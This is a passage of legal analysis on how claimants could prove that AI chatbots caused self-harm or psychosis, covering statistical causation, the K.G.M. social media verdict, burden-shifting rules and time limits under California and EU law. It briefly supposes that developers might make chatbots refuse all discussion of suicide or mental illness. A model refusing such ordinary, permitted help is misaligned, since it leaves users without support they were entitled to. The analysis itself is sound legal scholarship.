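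Under the traditional "but for" test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California juries instead decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. Even under this test, conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for independent causes that were each enough to produce the harm, like two fires that would each have burned down the same house.

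"Conduct" in that instruction means the act or omission the claimant blames the defendant for, so if the claim is about a missing safeguard, the jury has to answer the second question. The point arose in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), where a driver said a defect in her car had made her ankle injuries worse in a crash. California's supreme court held that the trial court should have given the jury a specific instruction on General Motors' argument that the crash would have broken her ankles anyway, but it let the verdict for her stand.

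The claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

A claim can succeed even if the user was already ill. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) tells jurors that a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. American courts also generally make defendants pay for the whole injury they caused, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. The developer has to persuade the jury that the illness would have caused the same harm by itself.

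Other people's choices can also count as causes. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that usually ended a defendant's responsibility, and developers make a similar argument about crimes by their users. The outcome depends largely on whether the act was foreseeable, and a developer that promised a safeguard against suicide or misuse will struggle to argue that it wasn't. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear operators as a precedent for AI companies, because these operators stay liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. The analogy would help a claimant establish responsibility, but the claimant would still have to show that better security would have stopped the attacker.

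### Vulnerable people who use chatbots more

Lonely or ill people may use chatbots more than others, so a simple comparison of users with non-users can mislead. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the American federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, explains this kind of confounding with an invented study of alcohol and emphysema. Drinkers in the study have twice the risk of non-drinkers, but only because more of them smoke. Among smokers, drinkers and non-drinkers both have a risk of about 8%, and among non-smokers both have a risk of about 2%.

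A chatbot's users could have a higher rate of serious self-harm than non-users even if the chatbot harms nobody, because more of them may have been vulnerable already. Suppose vulnerable people have 55 cases per 100,000 a year and everyone else has 5. If 10% of non-users and 18% of users are vulnerable, non-users will average 10 cases per 100,000 and users will average 14.

Researchers can account for earlier vulnerability by comparing vulnerable users with vulnerable non-users, provided they know who was vulnerable before the chatbot use began. If they measure depression only afterwards and adjust for it, they may remove part of the chatbot's effect from their estimate, because the chatbot may have caused the depression.

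A developer can always suggest a confounder that nobody measured. Green and colleagues warn that people used this tactic against the studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and say the critical question is whether the unmeasured factor could plausibly explain the result. That is quite plausible for a 40% increase in risk but much less so for a tenfold increase.

### The probability of causation

Once researchers have a fair comparison, a court can turn it into a probability for one person. The relative risk, RR, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, and the usual formula is:

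Probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

According to *INFERENCE*, a paper on causation in legal cases, smokers are 25 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer. The formula for estimating the probability that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk, gives 24 ÷ 25, or 96%. A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50%, so many American courts have required a relative risk above 2 for statistics alone to prove specific causation. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccination. Courts disagree about whether a claimant with a lower relative risk can succeed by adding other evidence.

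An invented example shows what the rule does to a claim about a broken commitment. The comparison here is fair, with no confounding:

| | Cases per 100,000 people a year | Cases among 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Without the product | 10 | 1,000 |
| With the product and the promised safeguard | 11 | 1,100 |
| With the product but no safeguard | 14 | 1,400 |

For the product as a whole, the relative risk is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4, so the formula attributes 29% of users' cases to it. For the breach, users should be compared with those who had the safeguard, which gives a relative risk of 14 ÷ 11, or about 1.27, and an attributable share of 21%. Both shares are below 50%, so on these statistics all 1,400 users could sue separately and lose, even though the breach caused 300 of their cases, three-quarters of the 400 that the product added.

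More detailed data could change the result. Suppose the product harmed only its million heaviest users. They would have 100 cases from other causes, 100 that the product would have caused even with the safeguard, and 300 from the breach. The breach would then account for 300 of their 500 cases, or 60%, and a heavy user could win on statistics alone. The developer knows who the heavy users are, so a breakdown by usage is one of the first things a claimant should ask for.

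A user's own records also help show whether the safeguard's failure caused the harm. If the chats show that a plan for self-harm began in a conversation where the safeguard should have intervened, causation is more likely for that user than for a random member of the 1,400. It is less likely for someone who barely used the chatbot in the month before the harm.

### Greenland and Robins's objection

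*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that the formula may not measure what courts think it does. Comparing risks over a fixed period gives the share of *excess* cases, which would not have happened by the end of the period without the exposure. But an exposure also harms people by making them ill sooner. Someone who fell ill at 55 instead of 60 because of the exposure is not an excess case in a study that ends when they are 65.

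In their example, soldiers witness a nuclear test and 24 develop leukaemia within 20 years, when researchers would have expected 18. The excess share is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. If the radiation caused six of the cases and had no effect on the other 18, the probability of causation is also 25%. But if it brought on all 24 cases five years early, it contributed to every one and the probability is 100%. The data are identical in both versions, so only knowledge of the biology, not a larger study, could tell them apart.

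The objection applies to the chatbot example because depression and psychosis often come in episodes. A chatbot might bring forward a relapse that would have come later anyway, and the 29% figure would not include these cases. The figure would also be too low if the chatbot helped some people and harmed others. If it prevented 400 of the 1,000 background cases and caused 800 new ones, users would still have 1,400 cases, but the chatbot would have caused 57% of them.

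The formula therefore usually gives a minimum. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, makes the same point. A judge should not dismiss a claim just because the relative risk is 1.4, since that does not prove that the chatbot probably wasn't responsible. But the claimant still has the burden of proof and needs some positive evidence that the true figure exceeds 50%. Damages may be smaller if the chatbot only brought an illness forward by a few months.

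Greenland and Robins also note that two causes can both be necessary for the same case, as when asbestos and smoking together produce a lung cancer, so the causes' shares can add up to more than 100%. This helps claimants, because evidence that a user's illness was a cause of 90% of the risk would not limit the chatbot's share to the remaining 10%.

### What research on chatbots shows

No published study appears to have measured the relative risk of suicide or psychosis for chatbot users, let alone for users of a chatbot that lacked a safeguard its developer had promised. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of companies' own counts, surveys, medical records and short trials of milder outcomes.

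Along with its October 2025 estimate of suicidal planning, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or over half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Like the suicide figure, this estimate has no comparison group, so it can't be used to answer either question.

Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 20,800 American adults and reported in January 2026 that people who used generative AI daily had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the formula would attribute less than a quarter of daily users' cases to it. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

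Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, six months apart. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This is what one would expect if troubled teenagers turn to chatbots more. However, six months may be too short for slow harm to appear, and the products have changed a lot since then.

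Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. Such cases help with general causation because they suggest how harm might occur. They don't show how often it occurs, since doctors seldom ask about chatbots and would not record patients who got better or noticed no effect.

Randomised trials deal with confounding because chance decides who gets which product. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, with text or voice and different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't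 show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier.

Researchers at Dartmouth did have a comparison group when they tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, those given the chatbot had improved more than those on a waiting list, and depression symptoms in the chatbot group had fallen by about half on average. This answers the first question for one carefully supervised product. It is weak evidence about a general chatbot that someone uses alone at night, but a developer could fairly cite it to show that chatbots can help ill people.

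The closest evidence on the second question comes from trials that change one feature of a chatbot. In trials with 3,532 people, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over a month, the relationship-seeking versions increased signs of attachment and gave no detectable benefit to psychological health. An expert could use this to show the effect of a design choice, although attachment is very different from the injuries in most lawsuits.

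In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's desired behaviour in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. This shows that the company could improve the safeguard, but not how many users the better answers would have protected.

A trial of the outcomes that matter most would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11 and 14 cases per 100,000, researchers would need about 2.2 million people in each group for a year. It would also be unethical to withhold a safeguard they believed would save lives. But developers often release updates to some users before others, and sometimes break a safeguard by accident. If the order of release was more or less random, comparing the groups' later health would come close to a trial. To make that comparison, someone would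 have to combine the developer's records with those of health authorities.

### Getting the science before a jury

When the evidence is this thin, much depends on whether the judge lets the claimant's experts testify about general causation. In *Social Media Cases* (September 2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court considered testimony from eleven experts who linked social media to harm in minors. She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which an appeals court held that experts could attribute a railway worker's lymphoma to diesel exhaust even though no study had reached that conclusion. The court reasoned that otherwise the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" would never get a trial.

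Kuhl let ten of the experts testify, although she found that many of their studies relied on correlations, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). But in 2023 a California appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a single trial to conclude that a diabetes drug caused heart failure and didn't consider studies that had found no such effect. An expert testifying against OpenAI would similarly have to address the Chinese study.

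Federal judges have recently been stricter about expert evidence on causation. In litigation over Tylenol in pregnancy, a judge excluded an expert who had not fairly considered whether genetics explained the link between the drug and the children's disorders (Winston & Strawn's *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping*). In March 2026 another judge excluded the general-causation experts in more than 100 cases that blamed heavy metals in baby food for autism and attention disorders (Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion*, 2026). The firm defends companies in such cases and approves of both rulings. The coordinated suits against OpenAI are in a California state court, which is better for the families.

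### The K.G.M. trial

The trial that followed Kuhl's ruling is the best recent example of how a jury deals with competing causes. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine.

The companies blamed other causes for the plaintiff's mental health struggles. MLex (2026) lists divorce and verbal abuse in her family, academic difficulties and social struggles. A defence expert ranked genetics as the first cause, according to California Insider's *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*. Her lawyers argued that some evidence about her family was prejudicial and tried to keep it from the jury, but Meta's lawyer played footage of her mother screaming at her (Mekelburg and Spoto,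 in *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History*). A family suing over a chatbot should expect a similar defence.

In its *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, Los Angeles Superior Court asked jurors whether the company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to the plaintiff and, separately, whether its failure to warn was a substantial factor. They did not have to decide what share of her illness came from her family. Meta described the jury's task differently, saying it was only to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram". It also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

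The question about warnings is close to asking whether the harm would have happened had the company behaved properly. Before trial, Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference because K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service. Kuhl left the point to the jury. The evidence included an expert's opinion that warnings should be large and prominent, and testimony from K.G.M.'s mother that she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone" had she known of the dangers (Los Angeles Superior Court (2025)). Parents suing over a chatbot could likewise testify that they would have acted differently had they received an alert. Such testimony is easy to give in hindsight, so a parent who had switched on other controls would be more convincing.

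After deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jury found Meta and Google liable on 25 March 2026 and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) puts Meta's share at $4.2 million and Google's at $1.8 million. When Kuhl upheld the award in June, she wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content K.G.M. saw. Both companies plan to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) and the companies' earlier statements.

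The finding against YouTube is more surprising. According to the company's data, the plaintiff averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). She had also used the rest of YouTube since early childhood, and her case included its autoplay feature. Even so, the result suggests that jurors may accept a fairly small contribution as "substantial".

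Calvert's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal* editorial board's objection that K.G.M. had experienced domestic abuse as a young child and that most children who use social media don't develop severe problems. The first point is serious, and the jury heard it. The second is weak evidence against causation, since smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

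Chatbot cases should be simpler than K.G.M.'s in one respect, because jurors won't have to separate harm caused by the design from harm caused by other people's posts. But the K.G.M. verdict doesn't establish that social media causes depression in general, and it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT does.

### Ways to relax the rule

Courts and legislatures have several ways to help claimants who can't pass 50%. Suppose each of the 1,400 cases in the example represents a loss of $1 million, so that the breach caused $300 million of harm. The rules would produce very different bills:

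| Rule | Who could recover on the statistics alone | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof above 50% | Nobody | $0 |
| Proportional liability | All 1,400, about $214,000 each | $300 million |
| Market-share liability | Nobody, without separate proof that a chatbot caused the harm | $0 |
| Increased risk counts as a substantial factor | All 1,400, in full | $1.4 billion |
| Developer must disprove causation | Nobody if the statistics are a sufficient answer, otherwise all 1,400 | $0 or $1.4 billion |
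| EU presumption of causation | The same, depending on how courts read "likely" | $0 or $1.4 billion |

Under proportional liability, each claimant receives the full loss multiplied by the probability of causation. Greenland and Robins discuss a version that Senator Orrin Hatch proposed in the 1980s for cancer after radiation exposure. Proportional liability is the only rule here that makes the developer pay for the harm it caused and no more, if the probability is right. If the breach also made some cases occur earlier, 21% would be too low.

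A British compensation scheme for nuclear workers with cancer pays in steps, starting with a quarter of the full amount when the probability that radiation caused the cancer reaches 20%. Under the same rule, an AI user with a 21% probability of causation would just qualify. Some American states allow something similar in medical cases, awarding patients damages for a lost chance of survival, but California's appeals courts have refused to do so.

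California's supreme court created market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The claimants developed cancer or other abnormalities many years after their mothers took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. They couldn't tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, and made each pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't supplied the mother.

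*Sindell* would not help most chatbot users, who usually know whose chatbot they used but not whether it caused the harm. Chatbots also differ from one another, unlike DES, which was made from a common formula. The rule might help someone who used several chatbots that lacked the same safeguard and whose accounts have since disappeared, if other evidence proved that one of the chatbots was responsible.

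*Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) concerned people who developed cancer after breathing asbestos from many companies' products. Because doctors can't identify which fibres started a tumour, California's supreme court allowed a claimant to prove that a company's product was a substantial factor in the total dose, and so in the *risk* of cancer. A chatbot user could argue by analogy that the missing safeguard raised the risk from 11 to 14 in 100,000. But in cases under the *Rutherford* rule, the claimant has already shown that asbestos caused the cancer, and only the source of the fibres is uncertain. Extending the rule to the chatbot example would make the developer pay for 1,100 cases that the breach didn't cause.

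Courts can also make the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how it happened. California's supreme court shifted the burden to the motel, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The same reasoning fits a developer that promised to monitor conversations and didn't, because monitoring would have created the missing evidence. In the example, though, the developer could answer with the statistics, which give a 79% chance that the breach was not responsible. Shifting the burden helps most when nobody has good figures, or when the court insists on evidence about the particular user.

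A legislature can instead lower the threshold. Congress did so in 2022 for people exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. They need to show only that a causal link is "at least as likely as not". That helps a claimant whose probability of causation is exactly 50%, but not one at 21% or 29%.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's directive combines access to evidence with shifts in the burden of proof. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

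Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but provides three kinds of help:

- The court presumes that the product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The court presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect.
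- If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, so long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Breaking a voluntary commitment doesn't trigger the first one, because the commitment is not a mandatory safety rule, but the breach may still help show a defect.

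In the example, a claimant would ask for the test results and release records that show the difference between 11 and 14. If the developer refused, the court would presume a defect but not yet a causal link. The claimant could then argue that self-harm is typical of a chatbot with no crisis safeguard. The developer would reply that self-harm is also typical where no chatbot is involved, and cite the 21% figure in rebuttal. The third presumption may not help either. A claimant with only these statistics fails if "likely" means more than 50%, and the directive doesn't specify a lower threshold. National courts will have to decide what "likely" means, and they may disagree.

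### The case against relaxing proof

One objection is that proportional liability pays the wrong people. In the example, about $236 million of the $300 million would go to the 1,100 users whose harm the breach did not cause, while each of the 300 users it did harm would receive about a fifth of their loss. Courts exist partly to decide who injured whom, and under this rule they would not decide that. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's distinction between an agency, which may restrict a substance despite a very low probability of harm, and a court, which must require more than 50%. On that view, penalties that need no proof of injury are the right response to harm spread thinly over many users.

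Small relative risks are also the least reliable. The earlier figures for vulnerable users showed 14 cases against 10 even though the chatbot was harmless. A court that mistook this difference for a real effect would make the developer pay for hundreds of injuries it did not cause. The 50% rule gives some protection against this error, since ordinary confounding is less likely to double a risk than to raise it by 40%.

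Developers might respond to wider liability by making their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide or mental illness at all, since they would pay for the harm their chatbots cause but get no credit for the harm they prevent. Such refusals could leave some users worse off if the benefits found in the Therabot trial carry over to other products.

The ordinary rule also produces large errors. If users can offer only statistical evidence, a developer pays nothing at a relative risk of 1.9, but at 2.1 it pays every ill user in full, including the nearly half whose illness had another cause. A developer that keeps the relative risk just below 2 can go on causing the same harm every year without paying any of its victims.

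Proportional liability is the fairer rule in principle when researchers have measured the effect of the breach well. Nobody has done that for chatbots, so a court that adopted the rule today would have to guess the number the award depends on. Shifting the burden of proof to a developer that failed to keep or produce the relevant records is easier to justify now. It doesn't require a reliable relative risk, and a developer can avoid it by recording which users had which safeguards.

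## Time limits and duties that continue after release

A claimant who can prove causation may still lose by suing too late. A statute of limitations sets a fixed period for suing, which normally starts once wrongdoing has caused harm. Under the discovery rule, the period can instead start when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. A statute of repose sets a final deadline counted from the product's sale or release, and it can expire before anyone falls ill.

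| Claim | Time to sue | Counted from | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or death, California | Two years | The injury or death, or its later discovery | None for most products |
| Unfair competition, California | Four years | The violation, or sometimes its discovery | None |
| SB 53 penalty | Probably one year | The violation; the effect of late discovery is unsettled | None |
| Federal securities fraud | Two years | Discovery | Five years from the violation |
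| EU Product Liability Directive | Three years | Knowledge of the damage, the defect and the company responsible | 10 years from release, or 25 for slow injuries |

### When the clock starts for an injured person

California Courts' *Deadlines to sue someone* lists a two-year deadline for lawsuits over injuries and deaths. The discovery rule extends this deadline for people who could not have known what had happened to them, but it helps less than one might expect.

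Christine Jolly was born in 1951 and learned in 1972 that her mother had taken DES, the drug in *Sindell*, while pregnant with her. Doctors found a precancerous condition that year, and in 1978 she had surgery to remove a malignancy. She tried for years to find out which company had made the pills, but the doctor who prescribed them had died and the pharmacist had no record of the brand. In March 1980 *Sindell* allowed women in her position to sue, and she did so almost a year later. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co*, Justice Panelli (1988) held for a unanimous California supreme court that she was too late. A claimant who suspects that somebody has wronged her must investigate and "cannot wait for the facts to find her". The time limit was then one year, and it had started by 1978 because Jolly already had that suspicion.

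Jolly had a good reason to wait, because before *Sindell* an appeals court had ruled that women who couldn't name the manufacturer had no claim. Panelli accepted that the result could be harsh but held that a favourable change in the law does not revive an expired claim. The *Sindell* class action had not paused the time limit on her claim either. A chatbot user who waits several years to see how the coordinated suits against OpenAI turn out could therefore lose the right to sue, even if those suits succeed.

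The court also noted that an investigation in 1978 would have turned up many articles and lawsuits about DES. Chatbots have had similar publicity since 2025, so a developer can argue that anyone who became ill after months of heavy use should have suspected the product early.

Time limits that start when a family first suspects wrongdoing are especially hard on families after a suicide, since they often blame somebody right away. In *Norgart v. Upjohn* (1999), parents sued the maker of a sleeping drug six years after their daughter died of an overdose. California's supreme court held that they had sued too late, partly because her father had suspected wrongdoing soon after the death, although not by the drug's maker.

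In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), the court softened the rule. Brandi Fox sued her surgeon after a stomach operation went wrong, and learned only from his testimony in 2001 that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned. The court held that her suspicion of the surgeon did not start the time limit for suing the stapler's manufacturer if a reasonable investigation would not have revealed that claim. The claimant must explain when and how they discovered the product's role, and why they could not have discovered it earlier. A family that first blamed a therapist and later found the chats on a locked phone could rely on *Fox*, but the developer would question why they had not unlocked the phone sooner.

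In California, not knowing whom to sue doesn't delay the time limit for suing. This could hurt a bystander whose system was hacked by an unidentified AI agent, although the state lets people sue unnamed defendants and identify them later. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994), the Supreme Court of California made a narrow exception for defendants that deliberately conceal their identity.

An early, milder illness does not always start the time limit for suing over a later one. In *Pooshs v. Philip Morris* (2011), a smoker had known of smoking-related gum disease since about 1990 but sued only after a lung cancer diagnosis in 2003. The Supreme Court of California held that a separate disease can have its own time limit. A user whose chatbot dependence led first to depression and years later to psychosis might make the same argument, but the developer would argue that these were stages of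 one illness.

### Pauses for minors and for concealment

California generally pauses the time limit on a minor's own claim until the minor turns 18, so a 15-year-old who discovers an injury can sue until their twentieth birthday. Parents suing over a child's death get the ordinary two years. A similar pause applies to people who lack the legal capacity to make decisions when their claim arises, which may help someone in a severe psychosis.

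If a company fraudulently conceals a claim, the time limit doesn't run while the victim reasonably fails to discover it. Silence alone usually isn't enough, so claimants have to show that the company misled them or hid something it had a duty to disclose. A published statement such as "our monitoring has found no sign of harm" could meet that test if the company had a study showing the opposite. But under *Jolly*, a user who already suspects that the chatbot caused the harm has to sue in time, even if the company is hiding the best evidence for the claim.

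### Deadlines for the authorities

California's *Business and Professions Code § 17208* (1977) allows four years to bring an unfair-competition claim. The state's supreme court held in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a dispute over recurring charges on leased copiers, that repeated breaches can each start a new period. If a developer promised monthly safety reviews and skipped them for six years, the state could still sue over those missed in the last four.

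Late discovery can also extend the state's time to sue. In March 2018, San Diego's city attorney sued Experian, a data company, for failing to tell people promptly about a data breach. The alleged failure dated from September 2013, four and a half years earlier. In *The People v. Experian Data Corp* (2024), the California Court of Appeal held that the discovery rule could apply and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide when the relevant officials had reason to suspect a violation. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), however, the US Supreme Court refused to delay the usual five-year limit on federal civil penalties until the government discovered a fraud.

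The penalty section of SB 53, California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15, sets no time limit. The state therefore probably has one year to sue, the default for statutory penalties under Code of Civil Procedure section 340. A California State Assembly analysis describes the same default for the attorney general's penalty suits under privacy law. In *Myers v. Eastwood Care Center* (1982), the California Supreme Court also applied a one-year limit rather than a four-year one to a penalty against a care facility.

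If that is right, some deadlines are close. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and critics objected publicly soon afterwards, so the state could hardly claim that it discovered the problem late. If the release was the violation, the attorney general has until February 2027 to seek an SB 53 penalty for it. If the violation was the missing safeguards in the Hugging Face attack, the one-year limit would end in July 2027. The state could argue that each day without a required safeguard was a new violation. OpenAI may also have agreed to pause the time limit, as companies under investigation often do.

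To bring a late claim over a hidden breach, the state would cite *Experian*. A developer would respond with *Eisenberg Village v. Suffolk Construction* (2020), in which an appeals court refused to apply the discovery rule to a claim that, like one for an SB 53 penalty, required no injury. In *Experian*, the California Court of Appeal distinguished *Eisenberg* because the city attorney had alleged real harm to the people whose data was stolen. The state might therefore need to identify people hurt by the breach before it could bring a late SB 53 claim, which would remove much of the advantage of enforcing commitments without having to show harm. It could still sue under the unfair-competition law, but the maximum penalty per violation is much lower.

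One year is too short for a duty whose breach may be visible only in internal records. A California privacy provision reproduced on FindLaw allows administrative cases to be brought within five years of the violation, not counting any period of fraudulent concealment. Another provision on FindLaw gives the state five years from discovery to seek certain environmental penalties. The legislature could add a similar period to SB 53. Five years from discovery would be best, but even five years from the violation would match how long developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents.

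### The EU's periods and how an update can restart them

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) starts the three-year period only when the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. This rule would have helped Jolly, because she never learned who had made the pills.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, the right to compensation ends ten years after the company placed the product on the market or put it into service, unless the person has already sued. The limit becomes 25 years if the person couldn't sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear. This exception probably doesn't cover an illness that appeared early but whose cause stayed hidden. National rules can pause the separate three-year period for suing, for instance for minors, but the directive has no such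 provision for the ten-year limit.

A correction published in May 2026 settled the directive's starting date. The directive covers products released after 8 December 2026, including a chatbot launched on 9 December.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Product-safety law decides what is substantial where it sets a threshold. Where it sets none, a change has to meet two conditions:

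1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

According to the recitals to Directive 2024/2853, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification. The new period then starts when the change is made. Smaller updates don't change the original date. For example, fixing a bug in a homework helper would not restart the period, but adding long-term memory and a romantic persona might.

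Because of the first condition, a developer could try to avoid restarts by listing in its initial risk assessment every ability it might add. That would be risky, since a claimant could use the list to show that the developer had foreseen the danger.

### One model's timeline

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in California and Germany on 1 March 2027. In version 1 of its safety framework, the developer promises to monitor conversations for signs of psychosis and to warn users promptly of any danger it finds. In January 2028 an internal study finds that long conversations make delusions worse. The developer hides the study and keeps telling the public that its monitoring has found no such effect.

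On 1 March 2028 the developer publishes version 2, which drops the promise to warn. A year later it withdraws the model and takes down the false statement. On 1 March 2030 doctors diagnose psychosis in one Californian and one German user. Somebody leaks the study on 1 September 2033.

Nobody has a claim on the day of release. The state's claims first arise in January 2028, when the company fails to warn users and its public statement becomes false. The table assumes that SB 53 covers the promise, which is doubtful because psychosis in individual users is not a catastrophic risk.

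| Date | SB 53 penalty | State's unfair-competition claim | Californian user | German user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028, framework revised | Open until the end of February 2029 | Open | No known injury | No known injury |
| March 2029, model withdrawn | Expired, unless late discovery counts | Open until March 2033 for the last false statements | No known injury | No known injury |
| March 2030, diagnosis | The same | Open | Open until March 2032 if the user suspects wrongdoing | Open for at least three years |
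| September 2033, leak | Open until September 2034 if late discovery counts | Expired, or open until September 2037 if late discovery counts | Expired if the user suspected earlier, otherwise open until September 2035 | Expired if the user should have known of the defect by mid-2030, otherwise open, at the latest until September 2036 |

Version 1 governs the failure to warn in January and February 2028, and the revision does not excuse it. From March 2028 the framework contained no promise to warn, so a claim for failing to warn after that must rely on the ordinary duty of care. The user can also argue that the company could not escape its promise to report a danger by rewriting it after finding one. The deception claim does not depend on either version, because the public statement stayed false until the company removed it.

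The Californian user who suspected the chatbot at diagnosis must sue by March 2032, eighteen months before the study leaks, and so would not have the best evidence. A user who suspected nothing, and could not reasonably have found the link, would have until 2035 to sue and would have the study by then. In either case, if the user had turned 14 on the day of the diagnosis, the pause for minors would keep the claim open until March 2036.

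For the German user, the final deadline is 1 March 2037. If the study had leaked in June 2037, the claim would already have expired, and the 25-year exception would not help because the illness appeared in 2030. A substantial modification in March 2028 would have extended the deadline to March 2038. Revising the framework or withdrawing the model would not have extended it, because neither modifies the product.

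### Duties after release

A claimant can sometimes avoid an argument about the release date by suing over what the developer did later. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, another influential summary of American law, recognises a duty to warn after sale when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, it can identify the people in danger and assume they are unaware of it, a warning would reach them and be useful, and the risk justifies the burden of giving one. A chatbot company can identify and warn its users more easily than a toaster manufacturer can, because it can send a message to every account. It could still write to past users after withdrawing a model if it had kept their contact details.

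American law is more cautious about requiring companies to fix products they have already sold. Under the same Restatement, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it to, but a seller that recalls one voluntarily must do so with reasonable care. California, however, lets juries find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product after learning of a danger. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has a weak argument that the product left its control at release, because it could have changed the system before each new conversation.

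The EU directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if a bad or missing update within its control caused the defect. It has control for as long as it can supply updates. The recitals make an exception for users who fail to install an update, though someone using a chatbot through a website has nothing to install.

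Neither system imposes a general duty to study every user's health. The broadest monitoring duties come from the developer's own promises and the European Code of Practice.

### The defence that nobody could have known

A developer facing a claim over harm that appears late will often argue that the danger was undiscoverable when it released the model. In California, this is a defence to a failure-to-warn claim if the risk was neither known nor knowable from the best scientific knowledge at the time. The EU directive has a similar defence, under which the company must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so its own ignorance is not enough.

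When harm appears slowly, the defence can depend on the date at which knowledge is judged. Article 11 of the directive refers to knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The recitals measure knowledge over the whole period of control, which weighs against reading "or" as letting a developer choose the release date for a product it still controls. Under the recitals' approach, the invented developer could not use the defence for harm that occurred after its January 2028 study, even if nobody could have predicted the effect in March 2027. The directive also lets member states keep existing rules that deny the defence altogether, as Finland and Luxembourg have done.

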